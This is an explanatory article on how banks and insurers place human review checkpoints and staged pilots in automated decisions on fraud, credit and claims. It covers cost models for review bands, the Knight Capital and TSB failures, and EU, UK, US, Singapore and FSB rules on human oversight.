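# Human review checkpoints and staged pilots in automated financial decisions

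## What staged pilots and human review checkpoints are, and why financial firms use them

Banks and insurers use software to make, or help make, decisions about whether to process a payment, flag an account for possible money laundering, approve a loan or pay a claim. A review checkpoint is a set point in this process where a person must approve, change or reject a decision, before or after it takes effect. A staged pilot introduces a system in steps. Each step gives the system more cases or more autonomy than the last, and somebody decides between steps whether to continue. Firms usually combine the two, with people checking many decisions at the start and fewer as evidence builds up. Neither practice began with artificial intelligence (AI), and two well-documented cases of what happens when they are weak or missing involve ordinary software.

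A bank can use human review for payments whose fraud risk scores fall in a middle range. Suppose a customer sends £1,800 late on a Friday to an account she has never paid before. The bank's fraud model compares the payment with her past behaviour and with earlier frauds, and gives it a risk score of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. This bank automatically releases payments scoring under 0.60 and blocks those scoring over 0.95. A score in between raises an alert, which marks the case for review, and the payment waits in a queue. An analyst sees the new payee and an unfamiliar phone, rings the customer, and then releases or refuses the payment.

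Here the person steps in before the decision takes effect. The bank could instead release the payment and have the analyst review it on Monday. Honest customers would not have to wait, but a thief may well have emptied the receiving account by then, so the review would mainly help catch the next fraud. The bank could also refuse the payment automatically and have a person review it only if the customer appeals. This costs little but catches errors unevenly, because customers appeal only the errors they notice and mind, and launderers will not report transfers that the system wrongly let through.

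### Forms of oversight

Practitioners use several overlapping names for these arrangements. Under approval of every decision, or human-in-the-loop, a person must agree to each decision before it takes effect. Under intervention by exception, or human-on-the-loop, the system acts by default and a person steps in when a case meets set criteria or something looks wrong. The £1,800 payment combines the two, since the system acts alone at both ends of the scale and the analyst decides in the middle.

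Overall command is the power to decide what the system is for, what limits it has, and whether the bank should use it at all. The people who hold this power never see individual payments. Shutdown is the power to stop the system at once. In practice, it requires a trigger, a named person with the authority to act on it, and another way to get the work done in the meantime. Appeal lets an affected customer reach a person after the decision has been made.

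A firm usually needs more than one of these, because they deal with different failures. An analyst who approves payments one at a time can correct a wrong score, but she cannot easily notice that the model has drifted across a million payments. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, takes a similar view. Its consultation paper, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), proposes that human oversight should fit the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. The FSB presents this as a set of options rather than a standard, but firms must use a particular form of review where the law requires it.

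Many banks seem not to have planned how to shut down a model that crosses preset boundaries. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, of whom 42% had no defined "kill switch" for such models. The research company FT Longitude produced the survey with Microsoft and SAS. SAS sells risk and compliance software, so it has an interest in banks appearing unprepared.

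### Two kinds of error, and the base rate

A false positive is a legitimate case that the system flags or refuses, and a false negative is a harmful case that it lets through. How many of each a bank gets depends on both the system and the base rate, which is how common fraud is. People tend to misjudge the effect of the base rate.

Take 1,000,000 payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. The system catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

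| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

So 900 of 10,890 alerts, or 8.3%, are fraud, and the analysts bother about eleven honest customers for every fraud they find. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of frauds that the system catches and *f* the share of legitimate payments that it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are real is

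*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is this small, the share of alerts that are real depends much more on *f* than on *s*. Raising *s* from 90% to 100% increases that share only from 8.3% to 9.1%, while cutting *f* from 1% to 0.1% increases it from 8.3% to 47%.

Overall accuracy is no help here, because this system classifies 98.99% of payments correctly and a system that flagged nothing would classify 99.9% correctly. A supplier who demonstrates the same system on a test file in which half the payments are fraudulent can truthfully report that 98.9% of its alerts identify actual fraud.

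Reviewing 10,890 alerts at five minutes each takes about 900 hours of work, which someone has to pay for. Human review of alerts also cannot catch the 100 missed frauds, however careful the analyst, because those frauds are among the 989,110 payments that raised no alert.

### Why firms start small

The two errors rarely cost the same. Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank £500 and a false alarm costs £5 in analyst time and customer annoyance. In the example above, the misses would then cost about £50,000 in total, and so would the false alarms. If annoyed customers close their accounts, the false alarms cost far more, and the bank has probably put its cut-offs in the wrong place. A bank seldom knows these figures before the system handles real customers, and a trial on one small portfolio is a fairly cheap way to get them.

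Some decisions are also hard to correct. An applicant wrongly declined for a mortgage can lose the house, even if the lender later admits the mistake. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, classifies decisions by their consequences and reversibility, and by how strongly they can be independently verified. Where mistakes are minor, reversible and easy to detect, the system may execute selected actions itself, within limits and with rollback. Where mistakes are serious and hard to verify, people keep the decision and AI mainly retrieves and reworks material for them. The scheme synthesizes other people's work and adds no new data, but it considers whether harm can be repaired, while a risk score measures only how likely harm is.

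Live data also differs from test data. A model learns from past cases, but in live use it has to handle new products, new customers and criminals who adapt. The problem is worse with purchased systems, because the buyer often cannot see how the supplier trained them. For firms that cannot get enough information from a supplier, the Financial Stability Board suggests something close to a staged pilot, with extra testing before deployment, first use limited to low-risk cases, and more intense human oversight, at least temporarily.

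The firm is also legally responsible for what its system does. The Financial Stability Board gives the example of a retail lender whose new machine-learning model performed somewhat better than the old one in initial tests but used hundreds of features in combinations that the lender could not trace. Before release, the lender's consumer-compliance experts found features that correlated with characteristics a lender may not use. The lender dropped those features, set a higher performance standard and planned close monitoring. By contrast, The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, found some firms that released automated customer journeys without sufficient testing and others that added governance only after deployment. The FCA expects named senior managers to be personally accountable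 for AI systems, and those managers will want a record of how the system behaved on a small scale.

Staff acceptance is a softer reason for running a pilot. Analysts who first use a new tool on a few hundred cases can learn where it tends to go wrong. If the firm applies it to their whole caseload at once, they may ignore it or accept whatever it recommends (automation bias).

### The complaint about perpetual pilots

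Some people in the industry, and some regulators, think firms have the opposite problem of getting stuck in pilots. In *AI Live Testing*, Towers (2026), a head of department at the FCA, describes "POC paralysis" (POC stands for proof of concept) and "perpetual pilots". The FCA's remedy is a programme in which firms with a mature proof of concept test it in controlled market conditions when they are close to deployment. Firms go through discovery, validation of their testing framework, and then tests of the system itself. The FCA looks at the whole system, including the people in the loop, not just the model.

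The complaint about slow pilots is fair, because frauds that a better system would have stopped continue in the meantime. The Financial Stability Board also warns that firms which do not adopt AI may be less able to manage fraud. The remedy is surely to give each pilot a gate, meaning written conditions it must meet before moving to the next stage and a date by which someone must decide. Without a gate, there is no point at which the pilot can fail or finish. There are some signs that firms are getting past the pilot stage. The law firm BCLP cites a Lloyds survey from September 2025 in which 59% of financial institutions reported measurable productivity gains from AI, up from 32% a year earlier, though this was a sentiment survey and so records what managers believe.

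### Knight Capital, 2012

Two failures from before the current wave of AI show what staged releases and a check by a second person can do. They are much more relevant to how firms release systems than to how well reviewers judge cases, because neither resulted from a judgement about an individual customer.

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost over $460 million on positions that its order router had built up in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in a settled order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

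Knight had written new code for a retail order programme that the New York Stock Exchange was opening on 1 August 2012. The code reused a flag that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that tracked when a Power Peg order was complete, and did not retest the function. Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it had no working counter. As a result, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks.

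Knight installed the release in stages, but all eight servers began handling the new orders on the same day, 1 August, when the exchange's programme started. Even a trial on a single server would have had a seven-in-eight chance of missing the fault, because only one server was faulty. A check by a second technician would have been a better safeguard, and the SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the deployment could have prevented the incident. Sending test orders through every server and comparing what went in with what came out would presumably have worked too, but Knight had no such comparison in place on the router.

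Approving orders one by one could not have helped, because Knight was making nearly 1,500 executions a second. Senior staff were watching and saw a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen did not display limits, raise automatic alerts or connect to the flow of orders. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that described the error as "Power Peg disabled", but staff did not generally read emails of that type. While orders were still going out, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and Power Peg started running on those too.

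An automatic halt would have contained the loss once it began. Knight had one for certain strategies of one trading group but none for the router. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, its first enforcement action under the rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### TSB, 2018

TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, spent more than two years preparing to move from the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a platform built by SABIS, the technology arm of its new owner, Sabadell. It made the main move over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and so did technology in the branches. Williams (2019), in *TSB board ‘lacked common sense’ in lead-up to IT meltdown*, reported that two million people were locked out of their accounts. Finextra reported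 that the failure cost the bank £366 million and that business did not return to normal until December. According to the Bank of England, the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of UK banks, fined it £18.9 million.

TSB and the law firm its board hired to investigate disagree about whether the bank staged the move. The firm, Slaughter and May, called it a "single-event implementation" and found that the platform was not ready for the full customer base, Computer Weekly reported. TSB (2019) answered that it had moved in stages, starting with cash machines, card payments, mortgages and the mobile app. It also pointed to nine successful rehearsals and transition events and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees.

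Both accounts can be true. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) describes an irreversible, "predominantly single migration event" that followed earlier steps which had caused outages and breaches of service agreements. TSB did not treat those problems as reasons to doubt its supplier, and took comfort from the idea that the platform would have matured by the main migration. The earlier failures were also relatively confined, so the warnings were milder than what followed. The 1,600 employees were about 0.03% of the customer base, too few to show much about capacity.

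Moving customers in batches might well have caught one important fault. The platform ran on two data centres that were supposed to be identical but were not. TSB had planned to test both running together, then accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. A first batch of customers using both centres would probably have run into the failed sessions while few people depended on the platform. Capacity shortages would have appeared only in later, larger batches, and the surge of calls to branches and call centres may also have appeared only then.

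TSB already had risk and audit functions, outside experts and a 972-page readiness memo, so adding reviewers would not obviously have helped. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that staff decided informally to test one data centre, kept no record of the decision and never escalated it. A written confirmation of readiness from SABIS, the supplier, consisted partly of expectations and good intentions. In a *Final Notice* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, partly because, according to the Bank of England, he had not sufficiently considered whether to investigate further before he assured the board that the supplier was ready.

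### How much firms automate now

The newest official UK figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. Of 196 responding firms, 86% use AI. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 80% already deploy AI agents, which use software tools to plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. Most of these agents recommend actions, and people make the decisions and carry them out. Only 2% of respondents had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, and buyers find the workings of such supplied systems hardest to inspect.

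Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the survey's detailed findings rest on 105 full responses, that the mix of firms and the questions have changed since the previous survey, and that the results describe the participants, not the whole sector.

Systems other than agents also make automated decisions, such as a conventional fraud-scoring system that blocks a payment. The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), counted uses of AI at 118 firms. About 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, and 2% were fully autonomous. The 2% figure for 2026 is a share of firms rather than uses, so the matching figures do not show that the level of autonomy has stayed the same.

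Banks expect automated decision-making to grow. In an FT Longitude survey reported by IT-Online, 76% of respondents expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031, and 18% had fully operational AI governance processes.

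## Which decisions law and supervisors require a person to review

Few laws require a person to approve a financial decision before it takes effect. Most instead let the customer reach a person afterwards or require the firm to be able to step in. Whether a decision needs human review depends on how much it affects the customer, whether software alone makes it, and which country's law applies. It also depends on rules for the particular product, such as limits on delaying payments, duties to report suspected money laundering, and some US states' laws on health claims. Supervisors also issue guidance, which mostly describes what good oversight involves and rarely names decisions that a person must make.

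| Where | Rule | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Binding | No solely automated decisions with serious effects, unless an exception applies; usually a right to human intervention if one does |
| EU | Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, Article 18 | Binding through national law, from 20 November 2026 | Human review on request when a credit assessment involves automated processing |
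| EU | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding, from 2 December 2027 for listed uses | Systems that people can oversee, and competent people to oversee them |
| UK | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Binding | Human intervention on request after a significant, solely automated decision |
| US | Interagency model risk guidance of 2026 | Guidance | Expert checks on models, not on individual decisions |
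| Singapore | Guidelines on AI risk management | Guidance, in phases from October 2027 | Human oversight in proportion to risk |
| International | The Financial Stability Board's 12 sound practices | Voluntary | Overseers with the ability, authority and incentive to intervene |

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the customer can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.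 Tighter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

So a lender that refuses loans automatically may be acting lawfully, provided that someone is available to reconsider the refusals. The law is less clear about the £1,800 payment in the earlier example. If the bank's system had blocked it without an analyst, software alone would have made the decision, but a refused transfer is often only a nuisance. Blocking the deposit on a house could be much more serious, and closing the customer's account would be more serious still. The preamble lists fraud monitoring as something national law may authorise, so a bank may have to look to national law for its legal basis.

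Adding a human reviewer takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the oversight is more than a token gesture, according to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An analyst who can see only the score and a "confirm" button would probably not meet this standard.

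The Court of Justice of the EU extended this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit information agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain the information it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how its scoring worked, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the lender had refused the loan.

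The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the customer could ask the lender for an explanation it did not have, but the agency that had the explanation would not have to give it to her.

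Under the ruling, therefore, how much the score influences the outcome matters as well as who signs the refusal. A lender cannot assume that having an employee make the final decision is enough if that employee nearly always follows a score bought from another company. The reasoning might extend to fraud scores from outside suppliers, though the court did not decide that. Customers will find it hard to contest a score without an explanation of how their data was used. In a later case about a refused mobile phone contract in Austria (C-203/22), the court held in 2025 that customers are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

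Article 22 gives a right to human intervention only to people facing solely automated decisions, so a firm can remove that right by adding a real but mediocre reviewer. A customer may be better off with an automatic refusal and a good appeal than with a hurried reviewer and no appeal.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive closes much of this gap for ordinary consumer loans. When a creditworthiness assessment involves any automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for an explanation, give her view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive does not cover mortgages.

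### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act sets no minimum review time or minimum rate at which reviewers must disagree with the system, but ministers can make regulations to clarify what counts as meaningful involvement.

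The larger change is that firms no longer need one of the three EU exceptions to automate most significant decisions, and can rely on ordinary grounds such as their legitimate interests. In return, they must tell the customer about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as the medical answers a life insurer uses to price policies.

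A UK lender can therefore refuse most loans automatically and put its reviewers at the appeal stage. The analyst who phones the customer about her £1,800 payment, however, almost certainly counts as meaningfully involved, because the analyst gathers information the model did not have and can release the money. The SCHUFA ruling does not bind UK courts, because it came after the UK left the EU, but they may take it into account.

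### Credit and insurance under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems according to their use, and Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. In finance these are assessing individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The credit entry explicitly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The list does not include motor insurance, home insurance or banks' monitoring for money laundering. The insurance entry refers to risk assessment and pricing, so it does not obviously cover a system that decides whether to pay a claim.

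The fraud exception depends on the system's purpose. A lender that uses one model both to spot forged applications and to judge whether honest applicants will repay would have trouble applying the exception to the second use.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the firm using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that builds its own credit model has both sets of duties.

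These rules do not require a person to approve every loan. The Act requires a second person's confirmation only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their biometric features. A lender could presumably automate its decisions and still comply if trained staff watched the results and had a working way to reverse or halt the decisions.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December date applies to Annex III, whose duties were originally due in August 2026. A system already on the market by then is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, which gives lenders a reason to keep old models longer. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

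### What the United States asks for

US federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender may not discriminate on prohibited grounds and must give applicants specific reasons for refusing them credit. A person does not have to review the refusal, so software can make the decision if the lender can explain it.

California's approach is closer to Europe's. From January 2027, state privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, including those about financial or lending services. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. However, the state's privacy law exempts data covered by the federal financial privacy act, which includes much of the data banks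 hold on retail customers.

Bank supervisors treat automation mainly as a source of model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued revised guidance on model risk, replacing guidance from 2011 (known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7) and a 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering compliance. The revised guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, but supervisors can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law.

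The revised guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It still covers conventional machine-learning models, such as those that score loans and payments. A bank that uses an agent to investigate fraud alerts therefore has to rely on its general risk management. This is a fairly large gap, given how many firms are introducing agents.

Under the guidance, banks should examine whether the design of each covered model is sound, compare its outputs with actual outcomes and keep monitoring it in use. The effort should match the model's importance. People with expertise do this work, but they judge the model as a whole. Neither the old nor the new guidance lists customer decisions that a person must review.

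The 2011 text called for banks to record and analyse overrides, which are cases where staff depart from the model's recommendation. If staff override a model often, or if their overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs work. The text also stated that critics inside a bank need incentives, competence and influence to challenge a model effectively. International guidance now recommends much the same for people who oversee AI.

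### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. MAS guidelines are not law, but how well a firm follows them can affect MAS's view of it. The AI guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Firms should meet the expectations on governance and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on controls throughout an AI system's life, including human oversight, from October 2028.

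MAS expects each firm to keep an inventory of its AI, recording approved uses and the people accountable. The firm then assesses the risk of each use, including how autonomous the system is and what would happen if it performed poorly. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that basic policies, such as a ban on entering client information, are enough for proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting, it adds, need closer scrutiny and stronger controls because they can unfairly deny people a service.

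This leaves the firm to decide where people should step in, and the firm cannot pass that responsibility to a supplier. MAS says a firm should consider restricting, suspending or replacing a supplied system if it cannot bring the system's risks within the firm's limits.

Firms can get more detailed help from voluntary tools. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes a March 2026 toolkit with a handbook for putting AI risk management into practice. Fintech News Singapore describes a framework for agents, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, which covers how a firm authorises an agent's actions, when human oversight begins and what the firm records. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

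### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The Financial Stability Board published the final version of its sound practices for responsible AI adoption on 15 October 2026. Four of the 12 practices concern governance across the firm, including the role of the board. The other eight cover individual systems, including risk assessment, data, testing, cyber security and suppliers. The practices are voluntary, but in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expected the June draft to influence supervisors because it brought together expectations that major regulators already shared.

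Practice 10 covers human oversight, which the Financial Stability Board's June draft called meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". A person can lack any one of these and still have the other two. An analyst may be free to refuse a loan but unable to tell whether the score is wrong. Another may spot the mistake but need a manager's signature to act on it. A third may have both the ability and the authority, but her bonus depends on how many cases she closes per hour.

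Incentive is the least familiar of the three because European legal tests concentrate on competence and authority. The draft suggested performance measures that reward the quality of reviewers' decisions. It also suggested having a system monitored by staff who had not designed it, and asking suppliers, before buying, whether their product allows effective oversight. Firms should track overrides and investigate reviewers who always approve an agent's recommendations (rubber-stamping).

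The FSB's final text is firmer about AI agents than the draft. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final text describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and asks for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) confirms that the final text, like the draft, matches the amount of oversight to each use.

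The Board also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final text warns instead that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that new tools or prompts can change an agent's actions and capabilities. This seems right, and it matters for review because a manager can usually infer something from a new employee's first hundred good decisions, but an agent given a new tool may behave differently on the next case despite a good record.

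### Does requiring a person work?

All these rules assume that a person with the right position and training will catch some of a machine's errors. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies, most of which restrict solely automated decisions, require human discretion or require human involvement to be meaningful. His first objection is that people cannot do what the policies require. In studies of automated aids, people often defer to bad advice, and when they override a system, they often make the result worse.

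Green's second objection is that a policy promising human oversight can make a faulty system look safe enough to use. When the system fails, the blame falls on the employee who approved the decision rather than on the managers who bought the system or the company that built it. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and give the public a chance to review and reject the plan.

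Green was writing about governments, which can jail people or stop their benefits, and banks have no comparable process of democratic approval. Banks do make many similar decisions and eventually learn how many of them turned out, so they can measure reviewers' performance better than courts can. But his point about blame easily extends to a fraud analyst with a long queue and a target for clearing it.

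Some financial regulators partly share this view. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board thought retaining overall accountability was more important.

The best reply to Green is that firms can design and test oversight. A reviewer may do badly because she sees the machine's answer first, has ninety seconds per case or never learns how her decisions turned out, and a firm can change all of these. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a bank should be able to state which risk each checkpoint reduces, and collect evidence on where reviewers catch serious problems and where they only add delay. He cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75%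 of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. His company sells software to firms building such systems, so he has an interest in fewer checkpoints, but a bank spending that much on review should still want to know what the review achieves.

Green would agree with much of this, since he also wants evidence that oversight works. But he wants it before a firm uses the system, and he would not let the firm proceed because it promised a better review screen. A staged pilot is one way to meet his demand, if the firm is prepared to stop when its reviewers miss most of the errors.

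European and UK rules require a reviewer to be competent, have authority and really consider the case. They do not yet require precise evidence that reviewers catch errors, and they set no minimum share that reviewers must catch. An analyst who reads every file carefully and is free to reject any recommendation could well count as meaningful human involvement, even if she misses nine in ten wrong refusals.

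## Choosing which cases and actions go to a person

Few decisions legally require a person, so banks and insurers mostly choose which cases their reviewers see. A bank can let a payment through, block it or pay someone to review it, and can work out the average cost of each option.

### When review is the cheapest option

Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if a fraud goes through, and *F* the cost of wrongly blocking an honest customer. Passing the payment then costs *pL* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Review costs *c* in analyst time, plus the cost of the analyst's own mistakes. If she catches a share *s* of the frauds she sees and clears a share *q* of the legitimate payments, review costs on average

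*c* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*F*

(In the earlier formula for alerts, *s* was the share of frauds that the system caught. Here it describes the reviewer.)

Suppose a missed fraud costs £500, a wrongful block £40 and a review £4, and the analyst catches 85% of frauds and clears 95% of legitimate payments.

| Probability of fraud | Pass | Block | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
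| 0.5% | £2.50 | £39.80 | £6.37 | Pass |
| 5% | £25.00 | £38.00 | £9.65 | Review |
| 20% | £100.00 | £32.00 | £20.60 | Review |
| 50% | £250.00 | £20.00 | £42.50 | Block |

Review is cheaper than passing when *p* is above

(*c* + (1 − *q*)*F*) / (*sL* + (1 − *q*)*F*)

and cheaper than blocking when *p* is below

(*qF* − *c*) / ((1 − *s*)*L* + *qF*)

With these figures the limits are 6/427, or about 1.4%, and 34/113, or about 30%. The range between them is the review band.

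The upper limit may look harsh, because the bank would automatically block many payments that are probably honest. This follows from assuming that a missed fraud costs 12.5 times as much as a wrongful block. If a wrongful block costs £200, perhaps because some customers close their accounts, the band runs from about 3.2% to 70%. Banks usually know their fraud losses fairly well but have only a rough idea of *F*, so the upper limit is probably the less reliable limit.

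The band also depends on how good the reviewer is. If she catches only half the frauds, it shrinks to between about 2.4% and 12%, and the bank should decide more cases automatically at both ends. Review is worth buying for at least some payments only if

*c* < (*s* + *q* − 1) × *LF* / (*L* + *F*)

In the original example, this means any price below about £29.60. The right-hand side is zero for an analyst who approves everything (*s* = 0 and *q* = 1) and for one who tosses a coin. Rubber-stamping is therefore not worth paying for, at least as a way to reduce these two errors.

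The calculation leaves out some things a bank should care about. Honest customers dislike waiting even if the analyst eventually clears them, though the bank can add this to *c*. The bank also learns from reviewed cases what its model gets wrong. And it has to measure *s* and *q* on its own reviewers.

### Why scores have to be calibrated

The band is a range of probabilities, but many fraud models produce scores that only rank payments. A score is calibrated if it matches how often fraud occurs, so that about 5% of payments scoring 0.05 are fraudulent.

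The £1,800 payment discussed earlier scored 0.82 and went to an analyst. With a loss of £1,800 and the other figures unchanged, the bank should send a payment to review when its chance of fraud is between about 0.4% and 11%. If 0.82 were a probability, the bank should have blocked the payment without review. Sending it to an analyst makes sense only if a score of 0.82 corresponds to a much lower chance of fraud.

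A fraud model's score can easily overstate the real probability of fraud. Because fraud is rare, developers often add extra frauds to the files they use to train models. If frauds make up half the training file but only 0.1% of real payments, a score of 0.95 that is correct for the training file corresponds to a real probability of about 1.9%. A bank that took the score literally would block payments that barely qualify for human review.

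To check calibration, a bank can group past payments by score and compare each group's average score with the share that proved fraudulent. This takes a lot of data for low scores, because a group of 1,000 payments might contain only one or two frauds. Small errors near the limits cost the bank little. Passing a payment with a 2% chance of fraud costs £10 on average, compared with £7.46 for review. With a 20% chance of fraud, the average costs are £100 for passing and £20.60 for review.

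A score can also be well calibrated when the bank sets its thresholds but wrong six months later. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, therefore separates a model's ability to rank payments from a bank's grounds for letting the model act alone. Deng proves that past data cannot by itself guarantee the current error rate of automated decisions. Nobody knows yet how this week's payments will turn out, and the past data is consistent with all of this week's automated decisions being right or all of them being wrong. The bank has to assume a limit on how quickly the error rate can rise, and it cannot work out that limit from changes in the scores.

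Deng's procedure starts with random audits of decisions, including those the system would make alone. Once the true outcomes are known, the bank calculates a cautious upper estimate of the error rate for each range of scores and adds an allowance for the age of the audits. It automates a range only if the total stays within a preset limit, and leaves everything else to analysts.

The number of audits needed grows quickly as the evidence ages. For a single range of scores and 95% confidence, about 300 audits without an error are enough to support a 1% limit on the error rate. If the bank's audits are two months old on average and it allows for the error rate to rise by 0.25 percentage points a month, it needs about 600. Deng's full method needs more because it tests many ranges repeatedly.

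These audits use the same analysts whose time automation was meant to save. Deng tried the method on three public datasets with simulated audits, assuming no change in risk over time. The system could automate 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of cases, but the total review workload was still 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1%. In the last dataset, of cryptocurrency transactions, about 19% of cases stayed with analysts, so audits of automated decisions made up more than half the work. Auditing less would have delayed automation. A bank that budgets only for the review band will probably have too few analysts.

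### More cases than reviewers

The limits of the band do not depend on how many payments fall inside it, so the band can produce more alerts than analysts have time to review. The 10,890 alerts in the earlier example needed about 900 hours at five minutes each. A bank with only 600 hours available can let a queue build up, spend a little over three minutes on each alert, or send fewer alerts to analysts.

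The effect of a queue depends on what happens to a payment when nobody reviews it in time. Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, lets the paying bank hold a suspicious payment for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates Pix with a rule that a payment goes through by default if no analyst has resolved its alert by then. Under this rule, an overloaded bank passes payments it had decided to review. If a team clears 100 alerts an hour and receives 110, then after five hours 50 alerts are waiting, and the next one will take half an hour to reach an analyst, which is the full daytime limit.

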